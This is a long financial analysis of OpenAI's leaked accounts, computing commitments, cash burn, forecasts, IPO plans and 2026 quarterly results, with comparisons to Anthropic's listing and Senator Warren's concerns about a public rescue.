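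However, Anthropic's record is short, and its largest bills are still to come. It has signed computing contracts worth $630 billion, about 70 percent of which it cannot cancel. Amodei himself has said that nothing could save a company from bankruptcy if it bought computing expecting $1 trillion in revenue and took in only $800 billion.

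## The argument that the business is unsustainable

OpenAI's critics see the same accounts as evidence that the company cannot support itself. Their strongest argument is that OpenAI can't cut research without losing customers to better models, and that its computing contracts commit it to far larger bills than it pays now. They say sales won't cover those bills, so investors will have to. Some of those investors are also customers, so the critics argue that total revenue overstates demand from everyone else. If all of this is true, OpenAI will fail when investors stop funding it, no matter how many people use ChatGPT.

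Zitron doubts that the company can ever become sustainable, but published the accounts with little argument. Writing for PitchBook two weeks before the leak, Rolfes made a more detailed case. He scored AI companies out of 10 on capital efficiency, quality of revenue, independence in computing, governance, and how well they can hold off competitors. OpenAI scored 4.8, Anthropic 8.2, and the data software company Databricks 8.9.

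The score is weaker evidence than it looks. Rolfes measures capital efficiency by dividing annualized revenue by all the money a company has raised, and OpenAI had received most of its money only two months earlier. Without that round, its ratio would be about 0.47 instead of 0.16. Anthropic's would double to about 0.76 without its latest round. Rolfes was also asking whether OpenAI was worth $852 billion, and an overpriced company can still survive.

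### Whether OpenAI could cut research

Edwards, the Fortune editor, thought research would be the hardest cost to cut because customers switch to whichever model is best. Rolfes's figures support this view. OpenAI's share of business spending on language models fell from 50 to 27 percent in about 18 months, while Anthropic's rose from 24 to 40 percent. ChatGPT's share of visits to AI websites fell from 86.7 to 64.5 percent in a year. The spending shares are rough because they come partly from Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, and because Rolfes interpolated the 2026 numbers.

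OpenAI has seen the effect in its own products. According to The Decoder, ChatGPT's growth slowed in 2025, reportedly because users disliked GPT-5, and recovered after the company released two "warmer" successors. OpenAI also treats research as essential in its plans. In early 2026, it expected to spend $32 billion on training that year, more than its expected revenue of $30 billion, and nearly $440 billion on training through 2030.

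But a company can lose market share without losing customers. ChatGPT grew from about 900 million weekly users in early 2026 to 1.2 billion in November, while Anthropic led in programming. Rolfes reports that 88 percent of OpenAI's business customers stay for at least a year. OpenAI could therefore probably slow its research somewhat without collapsing.

According to Smith, Friar said in November 2025 that OpenAI could break even if it wanted to. The accounts don't support this if she meant an operating profit, since OpenAI would have lost about $1.7 billion in 2025 even if it had spent nothing on research. If she meant cash, the company would have had to save about $8 billion, equal to 42 percent of its research budget. Cutting research by that much might not have been enough, because cutting research paid for with shares or Microsoft credits saves no cash.

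OpenAI might not need to cut research spending if it could stop increasing it. If spending on research, marketing and administration stayed at 2025 levels and the gross margin stayed at the audited 43 percent, the company would break even at about $62 billion of revenue (computed from the leaked figures). It now expects $105 billion in 2027. A freeze would probably slow sales, but they could fall well short of that forecast and still cover costs. The harder problem is that OpenAI has already ordered the computing capacity a much larger company would need.

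### Announced, committed and spent

Suppose a business says it will rent offices for 10 years at $1 million a year. It signs a three-year lease and has been there for six months. It has announced $10 million, committed $3 million and spent $0.5 million. Reports about OpenAI's computing often mix these amounts, and they also cover different periods:

| Figure | Amount (billions) | What it counts |
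|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 headline | $1,400 | Deals announced, over eight years |
| February 2026 target | about $600 | Planned spending by 2030 |
| Rolfes's total, June 2026 | about $1,200 | Obligations to seven suppliers, with some overlap |
| July 2026 presentation | about $856 | Planned computing and infrastructure, 2026–2030 |
| Count of contracts, November 2026 | $730 | Signed contracts at face value |
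| Audited accounts | $17.2 | Expenses to Microsoft in 2025 |

OpenAI may have cut its spending plans by much less than the drop from $1.4 trillion to $600 billion suggests. Ghaffary (2026), in *OpenAI forecasts its revenue will top $280 billion in 2030*, reported the two targets together, but the first covers eight years and the second only five. At an even pace, the original plan would cost $875 billion over five years. Because spending on new data centers starts slowly, OpenAI could spend only $600 billion by 2030 without canceling anything.

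Any reduction was also short-lived. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, notes that the July figure is 43 percent higher than the target of five months earlier. She adds that the July figure includes infrastructure, so part of the increase may be a change of definition.

AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), which counts signed contracts, provides the best estimate of OpenAI's actual commitments: about half the $1.4 trillion headline figure. Three cloud contracts make up $688 billion of that total: $300 billion with Oracle, $250 billion with Microsoft and $138 billion with Amazon. Much of the rest of the headline figure is probably plans to buy chips, which can change easily. In September 2025, for example, the chipmaker Nvidia announced a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI installed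 Nvidia's systems. By early 2026, this had become a $30 billion purchase of shares, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026).

Rolfes also puts OpenAI's computing commitments at $15 billion in 2026, $35 billion in 2027 and $80 billion in 2028. He warns that the 2028 amount exceeds projected revenue of $62 billion, but The Decoder reports that $62 billion was OpenAI's forecast for 2027. In 2025 the company was already forecasting about $100 billion for 2028, so the commitments would take up to 80 percent of revenue, which is still very high for a company that also has to pay staff and find customers.

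His schedule probably understates the bills. OpenAI's expenses to Microsoft alone already exceeded $15 billion in 2025. The Oracle contract starts in 2027 and averages about $60 billion a year, according to Sacra, though the first years may be cheaper. The schedule also totals only $130 billion, or 11 percent of Rolfes's $1.2 trillion, so either most of the $1.2 trillion falls due after 2028 or much of it isn't firmly committed.

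### Flexible contracts and cheaper computing

Friar says OpenAI's contracts are flexible, but outsiders can check this for only a small part of their total value. AIStockWire found that OpenAI can partly cancel its contracts with the computing companies CoreWeave and Cerebras, which are worth $42.4 billion. No public document gives the cancellation terms for the three big cloud contracts, which make up 94 percent of the total.

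Anthropic's terms are public and strict. It cannot cancel most of its contracts, and it owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimum payments whether or not it uses the computers. Amazon and Microsoft may well have asked OpenAI for similar terms.

A supplier can still agree to change a contract. In April 2026, Microsoft accepted a cap on its share of OpenAI's revenue, which Rolfes estimates will save OpenAI $70 billion to $97 billion through 2030. Suppliers are most likely to loosen computing contracts while computing is scarce, because they can rent the same machines to someone else. If demand for AI fell, OpenAI would want to cancel, but Oracle and Microsoft would probably be least willing to agree because they would have no other customers for the capacity.

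Mark Moerdler, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, sees little near-term contract risk for the large cloud companies (EconoTimes, *Analyst Sees Limited Near-Term Contract Risk for OpenAI's Cloud Providers*, 2026). He is more worried about smaller companies that only rent out computing, because they borrow at high rates and need demand to continue. Oracle has said that its OpenAI contract is fully funded (Dina, *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*, 2026). That presumably means Oracle has the money to build the data centers, but OpenAI still has to find the money to rent them.

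The fall in the prices OpenAI charges developers doesn't show that its computing costs are falling fast enough to make the business sustainable, as some people expect. GPT-4 cost $30 per million tokens (pieces of text) of input in 2023, and GPT-6.1 Sol cost $2 in October 2026, according to Sacra. OpenAI lowered its prices in 2026 partly to win customers from Anthropic and hold off cheap Chinese models, according to CFi.CN's *OpenAI算了笔惊人的账* (2026). Price cuts made for that reason reduce its margin.

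OpenAI's projections for inference costs are better evidence. Sacra puts them at $8.4 billion in 2025 and $14.1 billion in 2026, a 68 percent increase in a year when OpenAI expected revenue to more than double. If the projections were right, the cost of serving customers is falling as a share of revenue.

Cheaper computing reduces OpenAI's other costs less. OpenAI has so far responded to lower costs by training larger models, and a company that signs long contracts at fixed prices gains little if rental prices later fall. Rental prices may be falling now, since The Information reported unsold servers and lower rates in early December 2026. OpenAI could be worse off than competitors that waited to sign.

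### How long the money lasts

OpenAI had roughly $25 billion in cash at the end of 2025. On 31 March 2026 it closed a $122 billion funding round, led by SoftBank and several investment firms, with Amazon, Nvidia and Microsoft also taking part. The table shows how long the money would last at three rates of spending (computed, with the round counted as if OpenAI had received all of it at the start):

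| Rate of spending | $25 billion | $147 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 operating loss, $20.92 billion a year | 14 months | 7 years |
| 2025 cash burn, about $8 billion a year | about 3 years | 18 years |
| Expected 2026 cash burn, $45 billion a year | under 7 months | 3.3 years |

The 2025 cash burn is the right rate to judge how urgently OpenAI needed money at the time, but it is of little use for later years. OpenAI now expects to burn $45 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). That would leave about $62 billion at the end of 2027. In early 2026 the company forecast that it would burn $85 billion in 2028, and at that rate the money would run out around September of that year.

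The Financial Times similarly reported that OpenAI was on track to use up the $122 billion by 2028, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI sees cash burn nearing $280 billion by 2030*.

OpenAI could run out of money sooner because it may not have all of the $122 billion from its funding round. Sacra reports that Amazon planned to invest $50 billion, but $35 billion of that depended on conditions. If the round's total includes the $35 billion and Amazon never pays it, the money runs out in about April 2028. OpenAI also has a $4.7 billion credit line, which would cover about three weeks at the 2028 rate of cash burn.

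The critics are right that OpenAI needs outside money, as its own forecasts show, but they have been wrong about how soon. Zitron's October 2025 article, which Warren (2026) cites in her letter to the company, was titled "OpenAI Needs $400 Billion In the Next 12 Months". OpenAI raised less than a third of that amount over the next year and did not run out of cash, because announced deals don't all have to be paid for at once and partners pay for much of the construction.

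Investors may be less willing to fund OpenAI next time. According to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*, the company was having trouble closing a much smaller round by late 2026, and it has no credit rating from the major agencies, which makes borrowing expensive.

### How the forecasts changed

OpenAI's best-known forecasts measure different things:

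- The $115 billion is total cash burn through 2029. Malay Mail (2025) carried the report that September and noted that it was $80 billion more than OpenAI had previously expected.
- The $74 billion is an operating loss for 2028 alone. OpenAI expected to burn only about $47 billion of cash that year, and most of the difference is probably pay in shares and other non-cash expenses.
- The forecast of a profit by 2030 concerns a single year. It does not mean that OpenAI will have earned back its earlier losses by then.
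- The $278 billion is negative free cash flow for 2026 to 2030. Free cash flow is the cash a business brings in minus what it spends on buildings and equipment, so a negative figure is close to cash burn.

Rolfes also mistakenly puts OpenAI's cash burn through 2030 at $665 billion. The Information, which first reported the number, describes it as the cost of running and training AI, before counting any revenue.

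Comparing $115 billion with $278 billion understates the increase, because the $115 billion includes the cash burned in 2025 and excludes the $38 billion surplus that OpenAI then expected in 2030. The next table compares five forecasts over the same years. The first three totals are computed from the yearly figures in The Decoder, and the last two come from Stan.

| Date of forecast | Cash flow for 2026–2030 (billions) |
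|---|---|
| Early 2025 | $14 surplus |
| Autumn 2025 | $69 burned |
| Early 2026 | $179 burned |
| May 2026 | about $305 burned |
| July 2026 | $278 burned |

In early 2025, OpenAI expected to take in slightly more cash than it spent over these five years. About sixteen months later, it expected to spend over $250 billion more than it took in. The change came from OpenAI's repeated decisions to buy more computing than the extra sales would pay for, not from disappointing demand. Its sales forecast for 2030 rose over the same period, from about $200 billion to $350 billion. It now expected computing and infrastructure alone to cost $856 billion over the five years, more than its expected revenue of $840 billion.

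Defenders can fairly say that this was a choice. According to Smith, Altman argued in November 2025 that too little computing power was a bigger and likelier risk for OpenAI than too much. A company that expects more customers has reason to order more computers. But every forecast has shown several years of larger losses followed by a large surplus around 2030, and only the losses have grown from one forecast to the next. OpenAI expected a $41 billion surplus in 2030 when it planned to burn very little cash before then, and a $39 billion surplus when it planned to burn $218 billion first.

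Those yearly figures also show that a five-year total can understate how much money a company needs. On the early 2026 figures, OpenAI would have needed $218 billion by the end of 2029, but the total through 2030 was only $179 billion because it included a surplus in 2030. If the $278 billion also includes a 2030 surplus, it too understates the need. Even if it doesn't, OpenAI would need about $131 billion more than its 2025 cash and the March round combined, so it would have to repeat the largest funding round in its history.

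The fall in burn from $305 billion to $278 billion is less encouraging than it seems. Stan explains that burn could fall while computing costs rose because partners finance much of the construction. OpenAI doesn't pay for the buildings at first, but the partners will expect to recover their money through the fees they charge OpenAI.

OpenAI's year-ahead forecast was good for 2025, when revenue was $100 million higher than predicted and cash burn $1 billion lower, but poor for 2026. The company now expects to burn $45 billion in 2026, 80 percent more than it had planned. It has cut its forecast of cash burn in 2027 from $57 billion to $40 billion, so the total for the two years is almost unchanged. But the lower forecast assumes that revenue will triple from $35 billion to $105 billion. If revenue only doubled and costs stayed as planned, OpenAI would burn about $75 billion in 2027.

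### Whether advertising and business customers can fill the gap

OpenAI would need less from investors if it found new sources of revenue, the most ambitious of which is advertising. OpenAI projects $2.5 billion of advertising revenue in 2026 and $100 billion by 2030, according to Rolfes, who points out that Google took about 17 years to reach $100 billion and Meta about 15.

Advertising has grown quickly since February 2026, but not quickly enough to meet the plan. It reached $1 billion in annualized revenue in August, so sales up to then can't have been much more than $0.5 billion. To reach $2.5 billion by December, OpenAI would have had to sell about $500 million of advertising a month from September, six times the August pace. It will almost certainly miss that target. If it does, advertising would have to more than triple every year to reach $100 billion in 2030. An outside estimate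 that Warren cites, $25 billion by 2030, is more plausible. That much revenue would help, but it is less than a third of the cash OpenAI once expected to burn in 2028.

Revenue from business customers is stronger evidence against this argument. They bring in more than half of OpenAI's revenue, and annualized revenue from them grew by 50 percent in the first half of the third quarter of 2026, compared with 35 percent for the whole company, according to Sacra. Companies also pay for use beyond their subscription, so heavy use adds revenue as well as costs.

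The risk is that large corporate customers can bargain for lower prices. Palazzolo, in *It’s Contract Renewal Season, But Some Customers Aren’t Biting*, reports that many large companies are renegotiating their annual contracts with AI developers. Those that pay the most have the best chance of getting a discount, and they can threaten to switch to similar models from Anthropic or Google.

More revenue helps only if enough remains after computing costs. Rolfes estimates that OpenAI would break even with a gross margin of 54 percent on $30 billion of revenue, or 42 percent on $100 billion. These thresholds are too low, even though he is pessimistic about the company. A 54 percent margin on $30 billion leaves $16 billion, less than OpenAI spent on research in 2025. A 42 percent margin on $100 billion leaves $42 billion, but in early 2026 the company planned to spend $65 billion on training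 alone in 2027.

### Revenue from OpenAI's own backers

Cape Fear Advisors assumes that all of the $867 million from SoftBank and $303 million from Microsoft counts as OpenAI revenue. If so, the two shareholders accounted for $1.17 billion, or 9 percent, of OpenAI's 2025 sales.

Critics suspect that such payments are circular. If an investor puts $100 million into a startup and then buys $100 million of its software, the startup reports $100 million in sales even though no outside customer has shown any interest. The investor may also profit, because higher sales raise the value of its stake in the startup.

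The $1.17 billion can't explain much of OpenAI's growth. Without it, revenue would have been $11.9 billion, more than three times the 2024 total. Some of the $1.17 billion probably also reflects real demand. Microsoft sells OpenAI's models to its own customers and passes on part of the revenue, so some of its $303 million may have come from people with no stake in OpenAI. It is less clear whether SoftBank's payments reflect real demand, because the published figures don't show what it bought or how much its staff used it.

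For every dollar Microsoft paid OpenAI in 2025, OpenAI recorded $57 of expenses to Microsoft. Amazon plans to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, which has agreed to buy $138 billion of Amazon's cloud services. These arrangements make the suppliers' sales look stronger, not OpenAI's. The sales are real, since OpenAI receives and uses the computers. But like a carmaker that lends customers the money to buy its cars, the suppliers could lose both their investments and future sales if OpenAI can't pay.

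The circular deals therefore matter mainly because they could spread the damage if OpenAI failed. Its suppliers would lose their largest AI customer, and their shares in OpenAI would lose value. Oracle is the most exposed of the large suppliers, because OpenAI accounts for all $300 billion of the AI contracts that AIStockWire attributes to Oracle. Investors that are also suppliers have an extra reason to keep funding OpenAI, which makes a sudden failure less likely but would make a later one worse.

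### The question of a public rescue

When Senator Warren wrote to Altman on 28 January 2026, OpenAI's partners had borrowed almost $100 billion to build data centers for it. She was worried that the company might be preparing to ask taxpayers for help if its plans failed, which she called "privatizing profits and socializing losses".

She had some grounds for suspicion. In October 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to extend a 35 percent tax credit for chip factories to AI servers and data centers. It also suggested grants, loans and loan guarantees for American manufacturers, including makers of equipment for the power grid. On 5 November Friar said in an interview that the government could provide a "backstop", a guarantee that would help companies borrow for chips, and she answered "Exactly" when the interviewer asked whether she meant a federal backstop for chip investment.

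Altman contradicted her the next day, writing that OpenAI did not have or want government guarantees for its data centers and that taxpayers should not bail out companies that make bad decisions. Warren replied in her letter that he had not ruled out loans and guarantees for the AI industry as a whole, which would benefit OpenAI. She is right about that. A guarantee for a company that builds data centers would lower OpenAI's rent even if OpenAI had no agreement with the government.

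But subsidies differ from a rescue. Tax credits, which many industries receive, cost the government a known share of what a company invests. A loan guarantee is closer to what Warren feared, because taxpayers repay the lender if the borrower can't. Her letter does not cite any request by OpenAI to be rescued from failure, and David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, had said there would be no federal bailout of AI.

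Warren also estimated that OpenAI's commitments could exceed its revenue by up to $300 billion. She subtracted forecast sales totaling $1.1 trillion for 2028 to 2033 from the $1.4 trillion in commitments that OpenAI had announced. The estimate is too rough to be useful. It overstates the gap by assuming that OpenAI has to pay for every announced deal and by leaving out revenue before 2028, but it also understates the gap by leaving out all costs except computing.

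She asked whether OpenAI would share any gains from public support with taxpayers. According to Sacra, by July 2026 the company was in early talks about giving the US government a 5 percent stake, worth about $42.6 billion, through a fund modeled on the one that pays Alaskans a share of the state's oil money. They had not agreed on terms. The stake would give the public a share of any profits without requiring the government to lend or guarantee anything. It would also give the government a financial reason to keep OpenAI from failing.

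## The planned stock offering and the results of 2026

OpenAI filed for an initial public offering on 8 June 2026, a week after Anthropic, according to PitchBook (2026). Both companies filed confidentially, which means they sent a draft of the registration document, called an S-1, to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock market regulator, without publishing it. A company can then revise the draft in response to comments from the SEC's staff, or abandon the offering, without disclosing its finances to the public. In a short announcement, Anthropic described its draft as an "option to go public" and gave no price or number of shares.

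A company that files confidentially must publish its S-1 and every confidential draft at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Anthropic published its S-1 on 26 October and its shares began trading on 19 November, so the public had 24 days to study the accounts. Companies add the price last, and the cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed 16 days before the company set its price, still had blanks for the price range.

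An S-1 has to include audited accounts with their notes, the main risks to the business, and who owns and controls the company. Anthropic's was more than 300 pages long, with about 94 pages on risks, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*. The filing showed that five customers supplied about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue, nearly half came through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and 5 to 7 percent came from customers the company later found breaking its rules.

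Nobody outside OpenAI, its advisers and its investors has comparable information about the company. The leak supplied only the main totals, but without it, no audited figures would be public even now, six months after the filing. This matters to future buyers of OpenAI's shares, and also to anyone who owns stock in Microsoft, Oracle or SoftBank, because they already depend partly on whether OpenAI can pay its bills.

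### From autumn 2026 to 2027

In early June, reporters expected OpenAI to list in the autumn at a valuation of about $1 trillion. By 25 June the company was considering a delay until 2027 because technology stocks had become volatile, according to a Bloomberg report summarized in *OpenAI Weighs Delay of IPO as Tech Stock Volatility Rattles Advisers* (PYMNTS, 2026). Dina (2026), in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*, reported that Altman was holding out for that valuation. Both explanations could be true, since a volatile market would make that price harder to get. The leak ten days earlier is unlikely to have been the main cause, because the bankers preparing the offering would already have seen the accounts.

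In September, Altman told Fortune that OpenAI would not rush to go public (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*). By December, OpenAI was expected to list in the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*). If it lists after mid-February, SEC rules will generally require audited accounts for 2026 as well, so buyers would see results for a year in which both revenue and losses were much larger than in 2025.

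### How $20 billion and $13.07 billion can both be right

Until then, outsiders mostly have to rely on annualized revenue, the measure that Gizmodo distrusted. OpenAI had claimed $20 billion for 2025 and recorded $13.07 billion. The example below shows how a company can do both. The monthly figures are invented, but they add up to OpenAI's actual revenue for the first half and for the whole year (in billions of dollars):

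| 2025 | Revenue in the month | Revenue so far in the year | Annualized revenue (month × 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 0.55 | 0.55 | 6.6 |
| February | 0.60 | 1.15 | 7.2 |
| March | 0.68 | 1.83 | 8.2 |
| April | 0.75 | 2.58 | 9.0 |
| May | 0.82 | 3.40 | 9.8 |
| June | 0.90 | 4.30 | 10.8 |
| July | 1.00 | 5.30 | 12.0 |
| August | 1.14 | 6.44 | 13.7 |
| September | 1.33 | 7.77 | 16.0 |
| October | 1.56 | 9.33 | 18.7 |
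| November | 1.79 | 11.12 | 21.5 |
| December | 1.95 | 13.07 | 23.4 |

Annualized revenue passed $20 billion in November 2025, when the company had recorded only $11.12 billion of sales so far that year. If monthly sales stayed at December's level throughout 2026, the company would record $23.4 billion that year, matching December's annualized revenue.

But accounting rules don't define this measure, and a company can calculate it by multiplying revenue from a quarter, a month or even a single day to get an annual figure, as Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. OpenAI declined to tell her how it calculates its figure. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, writes that the figure combines income from active subscriptions with a projection of a year's usage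 based on recent data. If so, part of it is a forecast, and brief curiosity about a new model could temporarily raise it.

### The $70 billion that became $50 billion

According to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations*, news reports in late September 2026 put OpenAI's annualized revenue at $70 billion, based on information given to investors. On 8 October, the Financial Times reported that new investor documents put it at almost $50 billion.

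Sources told Axios that the higher figure counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*). OpenAI normally counts only its own share of some of these sales, so the lower figure does not mean that its sales fell by $20 billion. *OpenAI Faces $20 Billion Annualized Revenue Gap* (Blake, 2026) also attributes the gap to methodology rather than a collapse.

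The third-quarter results confirm that the $70 billion figure could not have been calculated on the same basis as the accounts. At $70 billion a year, September's revenue would have been about $5.8 billion. OpenAI recorded about $10 billion for the quarter, so July and August would have averaged only $2.1 billion, less than the monthly average in the second quarter. At $50 billion a year, September's revenue would have been about $4.2 billion, and July and August would have averaged $2.9 billion. That growth is steep but plausible for a company that had just released a popular model.

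Partner sales may not explain the whole gap. Microsoft paid OpenAI $303 million in 2025. If that was a fifth of Microsoft's revenue from selling OpenAI's models (the real share may differ), Microsoft kept about $1.2 billion. For partners to be keeping $20 billion a year by September 2026, the amount they kept would have had to grow about sixteenfold, while OpenAI's own sales roughly quadrupled. New partners such as Amazon could account for some of that growth. Even if they account for all of it, investors had reason to be annoyed that OpenAI gave them two figures $20 billion apart within weeks of each other.

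The accounting difference also affects comparisons with Anthropic, which reported $17 billion of revenue for the third quarter, but Anthropic was almost certainly ahead on either basis. Raising OpenAI's $10 billion in proportion to the gap between $50 billion and $70 billion gives $14 billion. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue, at most about $8.5 billion for the quarter, came through cloud marketplaces. Subtracting the marketplace operators' share would bring Anthropic down to $10 billion only if they kept more than 80 percent of that revenue.

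### Three quarters of results

The quarterly figures are a better test of the two arguments because they count sales already made. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, gives the results for the second and third quarters. He also reports that revenue grew 18 percent in the second, which puts the first quarter's revenue at about $5.7 billion. The first quarter's loss is Rolfes's estimate. The last two rows are computed from these rounded figures (in billions of dollars, except the last row):

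| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 5.7 | 6.7 | 10.0 |
| Adjusted operating loss | 6.9 | 10.1 | 10.9 |
| Adjusted costs | 12.6 | 16.8 | 20.9 |
| Adjusted loss per dollar of revenue | $1.21 | $1.51 | $1.09 |

The adjusted losses exclude stock-based pay, so they are not directly comparable with the 2025 operating loss of $20.92 billion. They are also calculated differently from the Financial Times's adjusted loss of $8 billion for 2025, which excluded computing credits as well.

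A third-quarter loss of $13.5 billion has also been in the news. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble*, takes it from the Financial Times, which noted that it exceeds all the operating losses in Anthropic's history. It does not contradict the $10.9 billion. OpenAI's pay in shares rose to $2.6 billion that quarter, according to 金融界, and the two amounts add up to $13.5 billion. (OpenAI's net loss for the first half of 2025 was also $13.5 billion, by coincidence.)

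The larger figure is the one to compare with 2025. OpenAI's operating loss per dollar of revenue was $1.60 in 2025, about $1.50 in the second half of that year, and $1.35 in the third quarter of 2026. Relative to sales, the loss therefore fell by about a sixth from the 2025 level. Comparing the $1.60 with the adjusted $1.09 would misleadingly suggest a fall of a third. In the second quarter of 2026, the loss per dollar of revenue was higher than in late 2025 even before counting pay in shares.

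The third quarter is the best evidence so far for the view that the losses are an investment. Revenue rose by almost half in three months. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), a Bloomberg report, attributes the growth to competitive new models, price cuts and a greater focus on agents (AI systems that carry out tasks for customers). Businesses supplied more than half of the growth in annualized revenue, judging by OpenAI's statements that its business sales doubled during the quarter and now make up most of the total.

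The cost of that growth also fell. From the first quarter to the second, OpenAI's adjusted costs rose by $4.2 billion and its revenue by only $1 billion. From the second to the third, costs rose by $4.1 billion and revenue by $3.3 billion, or about $1.24 of added costs for each new dollar of revenue. The figure for 2025 was $2.30, though that included pay in shares. The loss starts to shrink when revenue grows by more than costs, and OpenAI came fairly close to that point. But a single quarter with a successful release is weak evidence, especially after such a bad quarter.

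Critics can point out that the dollar loss still grew. OpenAI lost more on operations in the third quarter of 2026 than in the whole second half of 2025. Its cash use has also caught up with its losses. In 2025, OpenAI burned $8 billion, well under half of its operating loss. In 2026 it expects to burn $45 billion, while its adjusted losses will come to about $39 billion if the fourth quarter resembles the third. The argument that much of the loss uses no cash is therefore much weaker for 2026 than for 2025. Possible reasons for the higher cash use include equipment purchases, advance payments to suppliers and fewer computing credits from Microsoft.

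### Flat sales and a difficult funding round

OpenAI ended November with annualized revenue of roughly $50 billion, about the same as two months earlier, according to a Wall Street Journal report described by Forlini. That was about 20 percent below its internal target, which implies a target of about $62 billion. Huxiu's *OpenAI现金消耗预计达450亿美元，融资目标下调且年化营收增长停滞* (2026) reports that OpenAI had expected at least $70 billion by the end of the year, which would now require 40 percent growth in a month.

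The Journal's sources partly blamed GPT-6.2, the model OpenAI released on 17 November. Some early testers disliked it, and one recommended a model from Anthropic for programming instead. But the release can't explain why revenue was already flat in October. Price cuts and competition from Google may have contributed.

The stall weakens the investment argument, which assumes that spending on research and computing brings in more revenue. That was true of the model OpenAI released in September but apparently not of the one it released in November. If returns vary this much from one model to the next, OpenAI's spending is riskier than a steady growth rate would suggest. The stall also seems to strengthen the critics' claim that customers go wherever the best model is.

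Quarterly revenue may still be growing despite the two flat months. At an annualized $50 billion, OpenAI would take in $12.5 billion in the fourth quarter, 25 percent more than in the third, because sales were lower in July and August. The year's total would then be about $35 billion, roughly what OpenAI forecast. The risk of a shortfall is in 2027, when OpenAI's plan requires average sales of more than twice November's level.

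In reply, OpenAI told Fortune that it was "rapidly growing" into an "increasingly diversified business" and that annualized revenue from business customers had doubled in the third quarter. It also pointed to advertising and cybersecurity products. Huxiu's figures support the claim about advertising, putting annualized advertising revenue at $3 billion, three times the August figure. Huxiu also reports that ChatGPT passed 100 million paying users in early December. But the third quarter ended before the stall began, so the growth in business sales does not contradict the report. And if advertising grew while total revenue stayed flat, the rest of the business grew little or not at all.

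In September, OpenAI was also trying to raise $30 billion at a valuation above $1.4 trillion. Demand was weaker than hoped, so it lowered the target to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. By early November it had secured $11 billion. Landymore writes that investors complained to the Financial Times about how fast OpenAI was spending and how little they could see of its finances. An adviser to wealthy clients said none of them wanted to take part. AI stocks were falling generally, which may have made it harder to raise the money regardless of OpenAI's results.

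The shortfall does not threaten OpenAI's survival in the near term. The full $20 billion would cover a little over five months of spending at the 2026 rate, and a source told Forlini that the company has $130 billion on its balance sheet. If all of that is cash or securities it can sell quickly, OpenAI could fund its planned cash burn until about the end of 2028, a few months longer than its known funding at the end of 2025 and the March round would last. The shortfall is more useful as evidence about price, since investors who had previously offered OpenAI more than it asked for were not willing to invest at a $1.4 trillion valuation.

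### How public investors price losses

Gizmodo cited SpaceX as an unprofitable company that investors liked. SpaceX's June offering valued it at $1.77 trillion and eventually raised $85.7 billion, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026) and Nolan. So a loss alone does not put buyers off. But SpaceX launches rockets and sells satellite internet service, so its share price is weak evidence of what buyers would pay for OpenAI's shares.

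Anthropic's offering in November is a closer comparison. The company raised $81.3 billion, more than SpaceX had initially, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Its shares rose 17 percent on the first day (The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing*, 2026) and were 45 percent above the offering price by 4 December. The third-quarter figures for Anthropic come from its amended filing, as reported by Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, while OpenAI's come from the press:

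| Third quarter of 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10 billion | $17 billion |
| Growth from the second quarter | almost 50% | 47% |
| Growth from a year earlier | almost 3 times | about 12 times |
| Operating loss | $13.5 billion | $0.57 billion |
| Operating loss per dollar of revenue | $1.35 | $0.03 |
| Adjusted operating margin | minus 109% | 15% |

Anthropic's adjusted margin leaves out about $2 billion of charitable donations as well as pay in shares, so the last row flatters it slightly.

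Buyers evidently ignored Anthropic's net loss of $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026. About $94 billion of it came from a rise in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments, the same kind of charge that inflated OpenAI's net loss in 2025. Buyers also accepted about $895 billion of spending commitments, mostly for computing. If they treat OpenAI the same way, the $38.53 billion loss that led the first reports of the leak will hardly affect its share price.

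Anthropic's operating loss was 3 cents on each dollar of sales, and its operations brought in $6.6 billion of cash over the nine months, according to Sacra. Its success does not show that public investors would pay a similar price for a company whose operating loss exceeds its revenue. Anthropic's result also depended on which quarters were included. The latest quarter in its S-1 of 26 October was the second, which had an operating profit of $974 million. The amended version, filed a week later, added a third-quarter loss, mainly caused by expensive short-term computing.

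OpenAI is nevertheless asking for a price comparable to Anthropic's, relative to revenue. A valuation of $1.25 trillion is 31 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, whereas Anthropic sold shares at 22 times. If counting partner sales in full really adds 40 percent to OpenAI's revenue, its multiple is also about 22, although it loses much more per dollar of sales.

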